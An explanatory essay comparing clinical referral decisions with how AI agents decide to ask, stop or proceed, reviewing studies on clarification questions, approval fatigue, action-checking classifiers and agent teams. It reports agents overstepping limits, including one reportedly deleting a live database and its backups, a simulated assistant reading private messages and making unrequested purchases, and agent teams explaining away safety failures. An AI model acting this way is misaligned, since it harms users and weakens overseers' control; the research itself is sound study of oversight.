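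## When AI agents outside health care should stop and ask

An AI agent can edit files, run commands and send messages through software tools, so a mistake can do damage before anyone notices. Suppose a small company tells an agent to delete the old test accounts from its customer database. The agent finds 4,000 accounts labeled "test", as expected, but 300 of them made payments last month. These may be real customers with the wrong label, or an employee may have been testing the payment system. The agent has five main options.

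| Option | In the example | Nearest clinical step |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Delete all 4,000 accounts | Continuing the treatment |
| Ask a question | Ask the user whether the 300 are real customers | Asking the patient or the supervisor |
| Ask another model | Have a second model check the deletion | Consulting a colleague |
| Hand the task back | Give the user the list and let them do the deleting | Referral |
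| Stop | Delete nothing and explain why | Ending treatment without a referral |

Commercial agents already have several of these options. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's Operator, which asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some risky tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who can change the details before the agent acts.

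Here the agent should probably ask before deleting any accounts, because if the label is wrong for 300 of them, it may also be wrong for some of the other 3,700. Stopping is also a much better option for the agent than for a therapist, because the database will be the same tomorrow, while a patient may get worse if the therapist simply stops.

### Actions that can be undone

A therapist can't take back a call to the police, but an agent can often copy the accounts before deleting them. Under the threshold rule, an agent with a copy can accept a much higher chance of a mistake before it should ask. Suppose a question takes up five minutes of the user's time. Wrongly deleting the 300 accounts creates 50 hours of work if there is no copy and 20 minutes if there is one. Without a copy, the agent should ask if the chance of a mistake is above 5/3,000, or about 0.2%. With a copy, the threshold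 is 5/20, or 25%.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public interface were irreversible. If that is roughly right, agents could ask about every irreversible action without asking often. But the estimate comes from Claude judging each action on its own, and it can be hard to tell in advance which actions are reversible. For example, a backup doesn't make a deletion reversible if the same mistake can destroy the backup. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a company called PocketOS, where an agent that was supposed to be working on a test system reportedly deleted the live database and its backups.

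### How often agents ask

The largest dataset on real use comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to seek approval before acting (11%).

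Claude therefore seems to have some sense of when it is uncertain, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To find out whether it does, researchers need tasks where they know what information is missing.

Ji and colleagues built such a test from 69 maintenance jobs, many of them deletions like the one in the example. They worded each instruction in 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the intention and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They then tested five combinations of model and agent software without approval prompts. The agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary 56% to 68% of the time.

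Unclear targets caused most of the problems. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than necessary. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", this fell to 9%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have spread to shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). The threshold rule would have them ask far more often when a mistake would spread.

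Most of the models were small, so the leading models may do better. The software around a model also matters. The same OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own agent, and in 10.5% of runs in another company's agent. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking questions. If so, other developers could easily add one.

A test should also penalize unnecessary questions, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* does this (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). It uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five added gaps, such as a missing figure or two conflicting instructions. The agent could question a simulated human who knew the answers. The last two columns of the table correspond to sensitivity and positive predictive value.

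| Model, on database tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |

The score combines the two columns so that an agent can't do well by asking about everything. An agent that covered 80% of the gaps with 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5 out of 100. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward based on this score, it became better at both asking questions and solving the tasks. One weakness is that the simulated human answered only questions about the planted gaps, so some sensible questions may have counted as irrelevant.

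Those four models date from early 2026. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in October on 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs. It instructed the agents to question a simulated client before starting, so it measures how well agents ask, not whether they would ask without being told to. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects without asking anything, 49% after asking, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. Asking therefore closed about 60% of the gap between its results without the missing information and its results with the full requirements. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking.

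Timing also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that a question about the goal of a long task lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through. Questions about the inputs kept some value until about halfway. Asking anything after that produced worse results than never asking.

But an agent can't ask everything at the start, because it has to explore the database before it knows what is unclear. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task but not explore the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. The 300 paying accounts are a gap that the agent has to explore to find. It should inspect the database without changing anything, ask its questions, and only then delete. If it finds something strange halfway through the deletion, it should still ask, since Gulati and colleagues measured whether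 agents completed their tasks, not how much damage a late question might prevent.

### Approval by habit

Many agents also have a permission system that requires approval for certain actions, whether or not the model is uncertain. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, and they do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

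An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of this drop may be because the testers who saw the command late included more people who click quickly, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Even allowing for this, so few refusals make permission requests a poor safeguard.

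Permission requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show commands instead of effects. A request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that agents make it clearer whether an action can be undone, and that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

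Since August 2026, new sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code on most individual and team plans have, by default, had each action checked by a second model, a classifier, before it runs. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. This resembles consultation among peers, except that the classifier can overrule Claude.

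The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Simon Willison, a software developer, notes that it missed the other 11%, though he agrees that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to click "OK". Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, so readers can't weigh the extra safety against the work it interrupted. At Gusto, a company that uses the classifier, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, but it isn't clear how many of those blocks were necessary.

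### When the person asked is the customer

A trainee's supervisor knows more than the trainee and has a professional duty to say no. The person approving an agent's work is often a customer who knows less about the software than the agent does and wants the job finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that overseers have the expertise to evaluate the work and not benefit from its approval, but a customer may meet neither condition.

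In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time.

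Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. They had an average of 11 requests, compared with 18 in the first group, and the descriptions were in plain language, so neither tiredness nor jargon seems to explain the higher approval rate. Yan added people to this group after the initial randomization, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some approvals were probably sincere, since most people in every group were happy for the assistant to phone the airport about their flight.

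New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who have had 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to give the agent more independence while watching for trouble, as a supervisor might with a trainee who is doing well.

Even a user who can't read code may know things that the agent doesn't. The company's owner is a poor judge of a database command but probably knows whether the 300 accounts belong to real customers. By the logic of learning to defer, the agent should ask the owner about the customers and have another model check the command. The experiments fit this approach, since asking about missing facts helped agents a great deal, while people who had to vet commands mostly approved the dangerous one. But the simulated humans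 who answered the agents' questions always knew the answer, and a real owner may have to ask somebody else.

### Naming a safety lead

Companies also divide large jobs among several agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on safety and ethics, even though agents in a team might be expected to catch one another's mistakes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

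In the main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. An agent working alone had to choose between the goals. In a team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents that used the same model.

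The teams' programs had a sensitivity 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's when both used Claude Mythos Preview. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of agents using that model will behave on another task.

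The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they found it. Some agents treated the problem as somebody else's job or explained it away. Together, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. They accounted for much less of the gap in the news task, so diffusion of responsibility can't be the only cause.

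Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Requiring programmer agents to report any safety concern to the manager did not reliably help either. This rule is much like ordinary supervision, where the supervisor depends on what the trainee brings up, and it may have failed for the same reason, since a programmer agent that has tested only its own part of the program has nothing to report.

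Naming one of the programmers as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. Across the five models, this raised sensitivity in the sepsis task by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team. When the manager also set out the safety requirements in a document, the gain rose to 32 points. In the news task, the lead alone made little difference, but the lead and the document together improved the safety score by about nine points.

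The safety lead had the responsibility and authority of a named supervisor, and it could examine the work directly instead of relying on the other agents' accounts. It used the same model as the rest of the team, so the improvement can't have come from greater expertise. Giving one agent the job and the power to do it was enough to help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and other companies' models may respond differently.

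A team cleaning up the customer database could have such a lead check the whole deletion before it runs. The lead would still need the name of someone at the company to ask about the 300 accounts, because no agent on the team knows who those customers are.
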